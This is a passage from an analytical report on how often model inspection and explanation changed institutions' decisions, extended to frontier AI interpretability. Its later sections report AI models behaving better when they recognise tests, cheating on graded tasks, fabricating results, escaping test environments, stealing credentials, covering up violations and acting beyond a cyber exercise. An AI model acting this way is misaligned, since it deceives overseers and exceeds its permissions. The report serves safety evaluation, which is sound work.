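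This upper limit of about 5% is only weak evidence. The team had no category for explanation tools, so their absence from the list doesn't mean that none were used. If an official used Shapley values to discover that a model relied on a useless input, the team would probably have recorded the case as a concern about effectiveness. The share would be 8% if all five cases under "other" involved an explanation tool, and 16% if ten of the 31 effectiveness cases did. The 18 pre-emptive bans also add little evidence, because in many of them there may have been no system to explain. Without them, the upper limit rises to 6.7%. The formula also assumes a random sample, but the cases were not chosen at random.

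Both collections also have the wrong denominator for a base rate. They can show what share of abandoned systems were abandoned because of an explanation, but a base rate for explanations is the share of explained systems that were then stopped or changed. The two can be very different. If agencies explained ten systems and cancelled five of them as a result, and also cancelled 95 that nobody had explained, explanations would account for 5% of cancellations even though half of all explanations led to one.

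### Twenty-five cases by outcome and route

The cases in the earlier sections fit the question better because they include models that stayed in use. In 25 of them, somebody questioned or reviewed a particular model or group of models, and the institution's response is at least partly known. The 25 include the three findings from the CFPB's January 2025 examinations as separate cases, and exclude COMPAS, the experiments and simulations, and the X-ray models that researchers built to study shortcuts.

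Each case appears once in the table. If inspection contributed alongside a lawsuit or a loss, the case is under inspection.

| Outcome | Inspection | Outcome audit | Complaint, press or litigation | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model stopped | Pneumonia network, JPMorgan, Arkansas | None | SCHUFA, SyRI | Amazon |
| Model changed | New York grid, Idaho's formula | Care programme tool, Epic | None | Citigroup, Wells Fargo |
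| Choice of model constrained in advance | None | None | Idaho's replacement questionnaire | None |
| Single decision corrected | None | None | KSV1870 | None |
| No visible effect | Silicon Valley Bank | Card lenders, Apple Card | Dun & Bradstreet, Uber, Ola, Berlin bank, Hamburg company, Austrian agency in the 2026 ruling | Auto lenders' reasons, auto lenders' inputs |

Institutions stopped or changed the model in 12 of the 25 cases, and inspection contributed to five of those. No post hoc explanation is known to have exposed the fault in any of them, so the table has no column for such explanations.

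Some classifications are debatable. KSV1870 is counted under "single decision corrected" because the ban covers one customer, although nobody is known to have reversed the energy supplier's refusal. A stricter reader could also reclassify the care programme tool or leave out SCHUFA.

### Estimated rates

The low counts in the next table include only cases with good evidence that the explanation, or the duty to give one, contributed to the outcome. The high counts also include cases where it may have contributed. Disclosure here means that outsiders demanded to see how a model worked and their demand helped to end or change the model, whether or not they got what they asked for.

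| How explanation could matter | Low count | Added in the high count | Share of 25 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 3: pneumonia, JPMorgan, Idaho's formula | 5: New York grid, Arkansas, Amazon, Citigroup, Wells Fargo | 12% to 32% |
| Post hoc explanation | 0 | 1: Amazon | 0% to 4% |
| Disclosure | 3: Idaho's formula, Idaho's replacement, SyRI | 2: Arkansas, SCHUFA | 12% to 20% |
| Constraint in advance | 1: Idaho's replacement | 2: pneumonia, SCHUFA's new score | 4% to 12% |

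The rows overlap, so their shares can't be added. When each case is counted once, some form of explanation mattered in 5 to 11 of the 25 cases (20% to 44%).

The Arkansas case appears only in the high count because the court based its decision on the missing public notice. The New York grid case also appears only in the high count, because the only evidence is the developers' own account.

The low rate for post hoc explanations is weak evidence of how well they work, because few people in these cases probably used one. Many of the models were formulas or spreadsheets, and several of the disputes began before Shapley values were common. The lenders the CFPB examined are the most likely users, but they account for only three cases, and zero successes in three would be compatible with a true rate as high as 63%.

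The range for constraint in advance is probably too low. Lenders and software developers that avoid a model because they cannot explain it leave no case to count.

Outcomes in the disclosure cases differed by who owned the model. In four cases, outsiders demanded that a public body give reasons for its model's decisions or reveal how the model worked, and each time the body lost the model, changed it, or could not adopt it. Outsiders made similar demands of private companies in eight cases, and only SCHUFA replaced its model. One likely reason is that governments, like the Dutch state in the SyRI case, may have to justify their systems in court. But four cases are too few to show that public bodies generally change or abandon their models when challenged. According to Johnson and colleagues' data, Jordan's government refused to disclose the 57 factors in an algorithm that allocates cash assistance,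 and was still using it in December 2023.

The result depends as much on which cases are counted as on how they are coded. Someone sought an explanation from each of six European companies and agencies, with no known success. Leaving those six out would raise the range for inspection to between 16% and 42%. Counting only inspected models would raise it much further, because five of the six models in the inspection column were stopped or changed. But inspections that find nothing rarely become public. JPMorgan's first review of its value-at-risk model is known only because the bank then lost billions.

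### How reporting could shift the rates

Unpublished cases could move these rates in either direction, because successful inspections may be more or less likely than other cases to become public. A simple correction shows how much this matters:

$$\text{corrected rate}=\frac{ws}{ws+n}$$

Here s is the number of recorded successes and n is the number of other recorded cases. The weight w is the chance that one of the other cases becomes public, divided by the chance that a success does. It is one quarter if successes are four times as likely as other cases to become public, and four if they are a quarter as likely.

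| Assumption about reporting | Inspection, low count (3 of 25) | Inspection, high count (8 of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Successes four times as likely to become public | 3% | 11% |
| All cases equally likely | 12% | 32% |
| Successes a quarter as likely to become public | 35% | 65% |

A factor of four is only an illustration, but it isn't extreme. The European Central Bank's review of banks' internal models produced more than 5,000 findings that the banks had to correct. If 1% of those corrections came from reading documents, formulas or code, inspection led to at least 50 fixes, compared with eight cases in the high count here. If each of the 65 banks were added as a case, the rate for inspection would be between 3% (3 of 90), if no bank fixed a model because of something an inspector read, and 81% (73 of 90), if every bank did.

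More recoding will not narrow that range much, but a supervisor could narrow it by randomly sampling validation files and recording, without naming banks, how reviewers found each fault and what the bank then did.

### What the successful inspections had in common

In the five cases where inspection contributed to stopping or changing a model, people could read the relevant part, which was a list of rules, a spreadsheet or another fairly simple formula or program. The Pittsburgh team dropped a neural network, but it had found the fault in a readable model trained on the same data.

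In at least four of the five cases, the readers also had something to compare the model with: the doctors' knowledge of asthma, the calculation JPMorgan had approved, the method Arkansas's software was supposed to follow, or the records behind Idaho's formula. The model's workings were useful to them because they could make that comparison.

Most of the readers already had reason to suspect a problem, such as a growing trading loss or a sudden cut in care. The pneumonia team is the main exception.

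### Who read the model, when, and with what power

The cases differ more in who did the reading and what they could do about a fault.

| Case | Who read the model | Stage | Who could stop or change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia network | Its developers and their doctors | Before any use on patients | The same team |
| New York grid | Its developers | During development | The same team |
| JPMorgan | A reviewer at the bank | After losses had begun to grow | The bank |
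| Arkansas | Lawyers and experts for people receiving care | After care hours had fallen | The state, or a court |
| Idaho's formula | Lawyers and experts for people receiving care | After budgets had fallen | The state, or a court |

The developers could act on a fault as soon as they understood it, and in the pneumonia case they did so before the model could hurt anyone. They could drop the network because they were researchers with no product to sell, whereas JPMorgan's trading office had a reason to keep its model.

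In Arkansas and Idaho, outsiders had stronger reasons to look for faults, but they arrived later and had to persuade a court. Johnson and colleagues found that abandoning an algorithm through courts or enforcement agencies generally took years. The Missouri researchers were also outsiders, but they could read the algorithm before it affected anyone because the state had published it.

Finding a fault was not enough to change a decision when the reader could not or did not force the change, as at Silicon Valley Bank. In Chile, an independent audit found that an algorithm meant to identify children at risk was partly measuring poverty. The ministry responsible rejected the findings, and the algorithm was still in use at the end of 2023.

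## How far the record carries over to interpretability of frontier AI models

Most of the models in the 25 cases were formulas, scorecards or fairly small statistical models. The Pittsburgh neural network had about 600 parameters, while a frontier language model has many billions and can write software and work on a computer for hours. Inspection contributed to stopping or changing the older models in 12% to 32% of cases, and post hoc explanation in at most 4%. How far those rates apply to frontier models depends on what developers can learn from a model's internals and what they do with that knowledge.

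### Methods for reading a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called an activation. A single number in the list rarely means anything by itself, so researchers look for combinations that do.

One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few "features" out of many thousands:

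$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d f+b_d,\qquad \text{minimise}\ \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

Here x is the activation, f holds the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The autoencoder learns W and b, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises a sum of two parts. The first grows as x̂ differs more from x, and the second grows when many features are active at once. λ sets the balance between them.

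Researchers label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most. Anthropic did this for its model Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. An online summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, lists features labelled "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

To trace how a model reached an output, researchers estimate each feature's contribution. A common shortcut multiplies the feature's strength by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the feature changes. A feature with a strength of 3 and a gradient of 0.2 would have an estimated contribution of 0.6. Shapley values divide up an output in a similar way, but among known facts, such as late payments. A feature's label, such as "avoiding suspicion", is the researchers' interpretation and could be wrong.

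Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect one thing in a model's activations, such as deception or signs that the model is treating a conversation as a test. A probe that separates tests from real conversations shows that the activations contain information distinguishing the two, but not that the model uses it.

A more direct check is to change the activations while the model runs, which researchers call steering:

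$$x'=x-\alpha v$$

The vector v is the direction associated with a concept, such as recognising a test, and α controls how much of it the researchers remove. If the model then behaves differently, that direction probably affected its behaviour. DeGrave and colleagues used the same logic when they swapped the letters on chest X-rays.

The newest of these tools is the natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced it on 7 May 2026, according to Machine Herald's *Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders Turn Claude's Internal Activations Into Readable Text* (2026). Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations applies to its output, which may describe the activation wrongly even when it reads fluently.

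### What internal evidence altered before release

When developers release a major model, they publish a system card describing how they tested it. The following examples all come from Anthropic's models, so they are a poor guide to practice at other developers.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes experiments that suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. These features were active when researchers sent the model emails designed to trick it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

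Some of the model's good behaviour in tests may therefore have depended on recognising that they were tests. Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, disagreed about how much. One argued that test recognition could not explain most of the improvement, because some test situations looked just like ordinary use. Another replied that a scheming model would misbehave only very rarely anyway.

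Anthropic accepted that it needed more realistic tests but still released Sonnet 4.5, calling it its "most aligned model yet", as Futurism's *Out of Alignment* reports. The internal evidence gave readers a reason to trust the test results less, though finding such a reason did not strictly require looking inside a model. Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail tests on a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model so often wrote that it was being tested, according to a passage that the software developer Willison quotes.

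While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an automated system to sample training transcripts and flag those in which internal features for deception or cheating were active, according to *Section 4b* of an online summary of the system card. Earlier versions of the model had escaped their test environments, stolen credentials and covered up rule violations. *Overview*, another part of the summary, reports that features for concealment and manipulation were active during this behaviour. That strengthened the diagnosis of known incidents. Anthropic did restrict access to Mythos Preview, but because the model was so capable at cyberattacks.

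The third example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. An AI investigator using a natural language autoencoder searched transcripts for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model. The results fell into ten patterns. In one, the model got around a control while internally representing the act as wrong. Anthropic judged that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern.

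In one session the model had no tools for running code, yet it reported that one of its game strategies had won "in my runs". In the autoencoder's description of the activations, the model was inventing the result. Anyone who noticed the missing tools could have caught the false claim, but the internal evidence also suggested that it was not an honest mistake, which could matter for choosing a fix.

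| Model | Internal evidence | What it altered | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Suppressing signs of test recognition sometimes increased misbehaviour | Confidence in the test results | Went ahead |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Features for concealment were active in earlier versions | The diagnosis of known incidents | Restricted because of cyber capabilities |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Ten patterns in which internal states and text differed | Nothing stated | Went ahead |

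In a fourth, similar case, Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless actions and internally represented them as transgressive at the time. Anthropic released that model too.

All four count as having no visible effect by the standard used for the older cases. But developers don't have to publish every change they make during training, so internal evidence may have led to fixes that outsiders don't know about.

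The September system card reports two changes that came about in other ways. Anthropic reviewed its training data and found that some computer-use exercises had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, so it removed those exercises from future training. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic acknowledges in the card that outside evaluators caught those incidents and its internal evaluations did not.

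### Explanations for the developer

Many explanations in the older record went to people with no power over the model, such as CK in Vienna or the Uber drivers in Amsterdam. Frontier interpretability mainly informs the developer, who can retrain the model, restrict it or withhold it from release.

Developers can also examine a model early. *Claude Mythos Preview*, on jc-aiwiki.pages.dev, reports that a team that included interpretability researchers spent 24 hours checking Mythos Preview before Anthropic let its staff use it as an agent in internal tools. Developers can act on what they find, as the pneumonia and New York grid teams could, so this difference should raise the expected rate of changed decisions.

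### Size and the lack of a specification

Unlike most of the models in the successful inspections, a language model has neither readable workings nor a specification to compare them with. Anthropic's constitution describes how Claude should behave, but nobody can check it line by line against billions of parameters. Even the hospital readmission model, with about 4,000 readable terms, was too large to examine in full.

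Anthropic handles the volume of material partly by having Claude models read it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier assessment, warns that evaluators from the same model family may share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more lenient towards transcripts, by 0.1 points out of 10, when told that Claude had written them.

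The investigator for Mythos 5.1 also looked mainly at transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. Internal evidence used this way helps more to explain known problems than to find new ones. The description of the prediction target played a similar role for the hospital algorithms.

Interpretability can, however, find things that a model's text does not show. According to Digital Applied (2026), in coding exercises where cheating was a high risk, about 24% of Fable 5's training episodes contained hidden signs that the model was treating its work as graded. Almost none of this appeared in its written reasoning. It affected how the model presented its work, not the code. Overall, the size of frontier models and the lack of a specification should considerably lower the rate at which we expect explanations to change decisions.

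### Voluntary practice

Some rules apply to frontier developers. Anthropic has a compliance framework that covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models. But developers still seem largely free to choose whether to examine a model's internals, and US guidance on bank models excludes generative AI.

Outside reviewers also depend on the company's cooperation. In October 2026 three researchers at METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's report and that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and their conclusions did not change. They expected the terms of future reviews to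 be different. A court can order disclosure and appoint its own expert, as the Vienna court did, but these reviewers had to accept what the company gave them.

People who choose to examine a model may look harder than people filling in a compulsory form. The pneumonia and New York grid teams, for example, had no duty to explain anything. But a company can ignore a voluntary finding, or stop looking, without breaking a rule. On balance, explanations should change decisions slightly less often when the work is voluntary.

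### Harms without outcome data

A lender can eventually compare its predictions with actual defaults, but nobody can make that comparison for a catastrophe that has not happened. A serious fault in a frontier model may also appear only in rare situations.

Some faults do show up in ordinary testing, from the model's behaviour alone. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on a cybersecurity exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

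Rarer behaviour is much harder to catch. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 ran about 4,100 investigations. If a behaviour appeared in one investigation in 100,000, the chance of seeing it at least once would be

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{4{,}100}\approx 4\%$$

The released model would show the behaviour about ten times in a million similar situations. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

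Like the asthma rule, internal evidence could reveal a dangerous tendency before it causes harm, so this difference should raise the expected rate of changed decisions. But without outcomes, it is also harder to confirm that a worrying feature is dangerous, and a developer can more easily decide that it isn't.

### Models that recognise tests

Newer language models may behave differently when a validator is watching, whereas a scorecard gives the same result either way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

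| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A developer who saw only the 7% would underestimate the newer model's cheating in the other condition by a factor of almost five. The result comes from one artificial task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Anthropic used internal evidence to measure test recognition in the same model. An AI judge scored audit transcripts from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the internal readouts linked recognising a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts and Mythos 5.1 in 35%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports these figures and criticises the system card for offering little or no estimate of how much the recognition changes the model's behaviour.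 Without such an estimate, readers don't know how far to discount the audit's results.

Recognising tests may often have a small effect on a model's behaviour. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal states could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Even so, if models behave better when tested, outcome audits become less reliable and internal evidence more valuable. This should raise the expected rate at which explanations change decisions, especially if developers repeat the steering experiments and publish how much behaviour changes.

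### Pressure to release

Unlike the Pittsburgh researchers, frontier developers compete for customers, and they release models quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a faster and cheaper successor on 9 November, ten weeks after the system card for the previous version. A team that finds something ambiguous in a model's internals has little time to investigate it, and delaying a release is expensive.

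Vague thresholds make it easier to go ahead. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides the risk category by overall impression, although "most of the time this results in good decisions". For biological risks, Mowshowitz asked what test result would have crossed the threshold. The same question applies to internal evidence. If test recognition in 43% of transcripts was acceptable, a reader might ask whether 60% would have been.

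Commercial pressure should lower the rate at which we expect interpretability findings to change decisions. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview shows that a developer will sometimes give up sales for safety, but that decision was based on what the model could do, which is easier to demonstrate than what one of a model's internal features means.

### Two readings of the record

A sceptic about interpretability's effect on decisions can point out that the most favourable conditions for it already exist. Anthropic's researchers work inside the company, have full access to the model and examine it before release. They found signs that a model represented its own actions as wrong, and the company still released it. At Silicon Valley Bank, too, people could see the problem in the measurements and nobody forced a change. Participants in the dog-breed experiments also needed to be told which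 fault to look for, and the worst fault in a frontier model may be one that nobody has thought of.

Critics of the comparison can reply that the older cases mostly involved outsiders asking reluctant organisations for information, and that the tools of the time could describe a model but not intervene in it. Steering showed how Sonnet 4.5 behaved when signs of test recognition were weaker, which no Shapley value or adverse-action notice could have shown. Natural language autoencoders were less than four months old when the September system card came out. A tool that has never stopped a release can still be valuable if none of the models it has examined had a fault serious enough to justify stopping one.

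The older record is probably a better guide to how organisations behave than to what the new tools can detect. Incentives and authority affected outcomes whether the model was a spreadsheet or a neural network, and there is no obvious reason why AI companies would be exempt. The record offers little evidence on whether a feature or a steering experiment can expose a dangerous tendency, because hardly anyone in the 25 cases had a comparable tool.

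### An illustrative adjustment

A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on the differences. It estimates the chance that examining a model's internals contributes to the developer changing the model or holding it back. Each difference gets a factor that multiplies the odds, and the odds are then turned back into a rate:

$$\text{odds}=\frac{r}{1-r}\times m_1\times m_2\times\cdots\times m_6,\qquad \text{adjusted rate}=\frac{\text{odds}}{1+\text{odds}}$$

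Here r is the starting rate and the m terms are the six factors. All the factors are invented, because nobody has measured them.

| Difference | Sceptical factor | Hopeful factor |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reads the explanation | 1.5 | 3 |
| The model is huge and has no specification | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The practice is largely voluntary | 0.5 | 1 |
| Outcome data are missing | 1 | 2 |
| The model may recognise a test | 1 | 1.5 |
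| There is pressure to release | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All six multiplied | 0.075 | 3.6 |

A starting rate of 12%, the low count for inspection, means odds of 3 to 22, or about 0.136. Multiplying those odds by 0.075 gives about 0.010, or a rate of 1%, while multiplying them by 3.6 gives about 0.49, or a rate of 33%.

| Starting rate | Sceptical result | Hopeful result |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (high count for post hoc explanation) | 0.3% | 13% |
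| 12% (low count for inspection) | 1% | 33% |
| 32% (high count for inspection) | 3% | 63% |

Frontier interpretability resembles both inspection and post hoc explanation, so the choice of starting rate matters. The low count for post hoc explanation was zero, and multiplying a rate of zero by any adjustment factor still gives zero.

The four Anthropic releases provide a weak check on the rate. If the true rate were 63%, the chance of seeing no change in any of the four would be only 2%. At 33% it would be 20%, and at 1% it would be 96%. The releases count against the 63% rate but hardly distinguish between 33% and 1%. They are weaker evidence than four independent cases would be, because they come from one company using similar methods. Some changes may also be unpublished.

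The calculation also suggests that better tools would achieve little by themselves. Starting from 12% in the sceptical column, if tools improved until a model's size and lack of a specification no longer mattered, that factor would become 1 and the rate would rise from 1% to 5%. If rules instead removed the effects of voluntary practice and commercial pressure, the rate would reach 4%. Doing both would raise it to 17%. These figures assume that the factors are independent, which they may not be, because clearer findings would also be harder for a company under pressure to dismiss.
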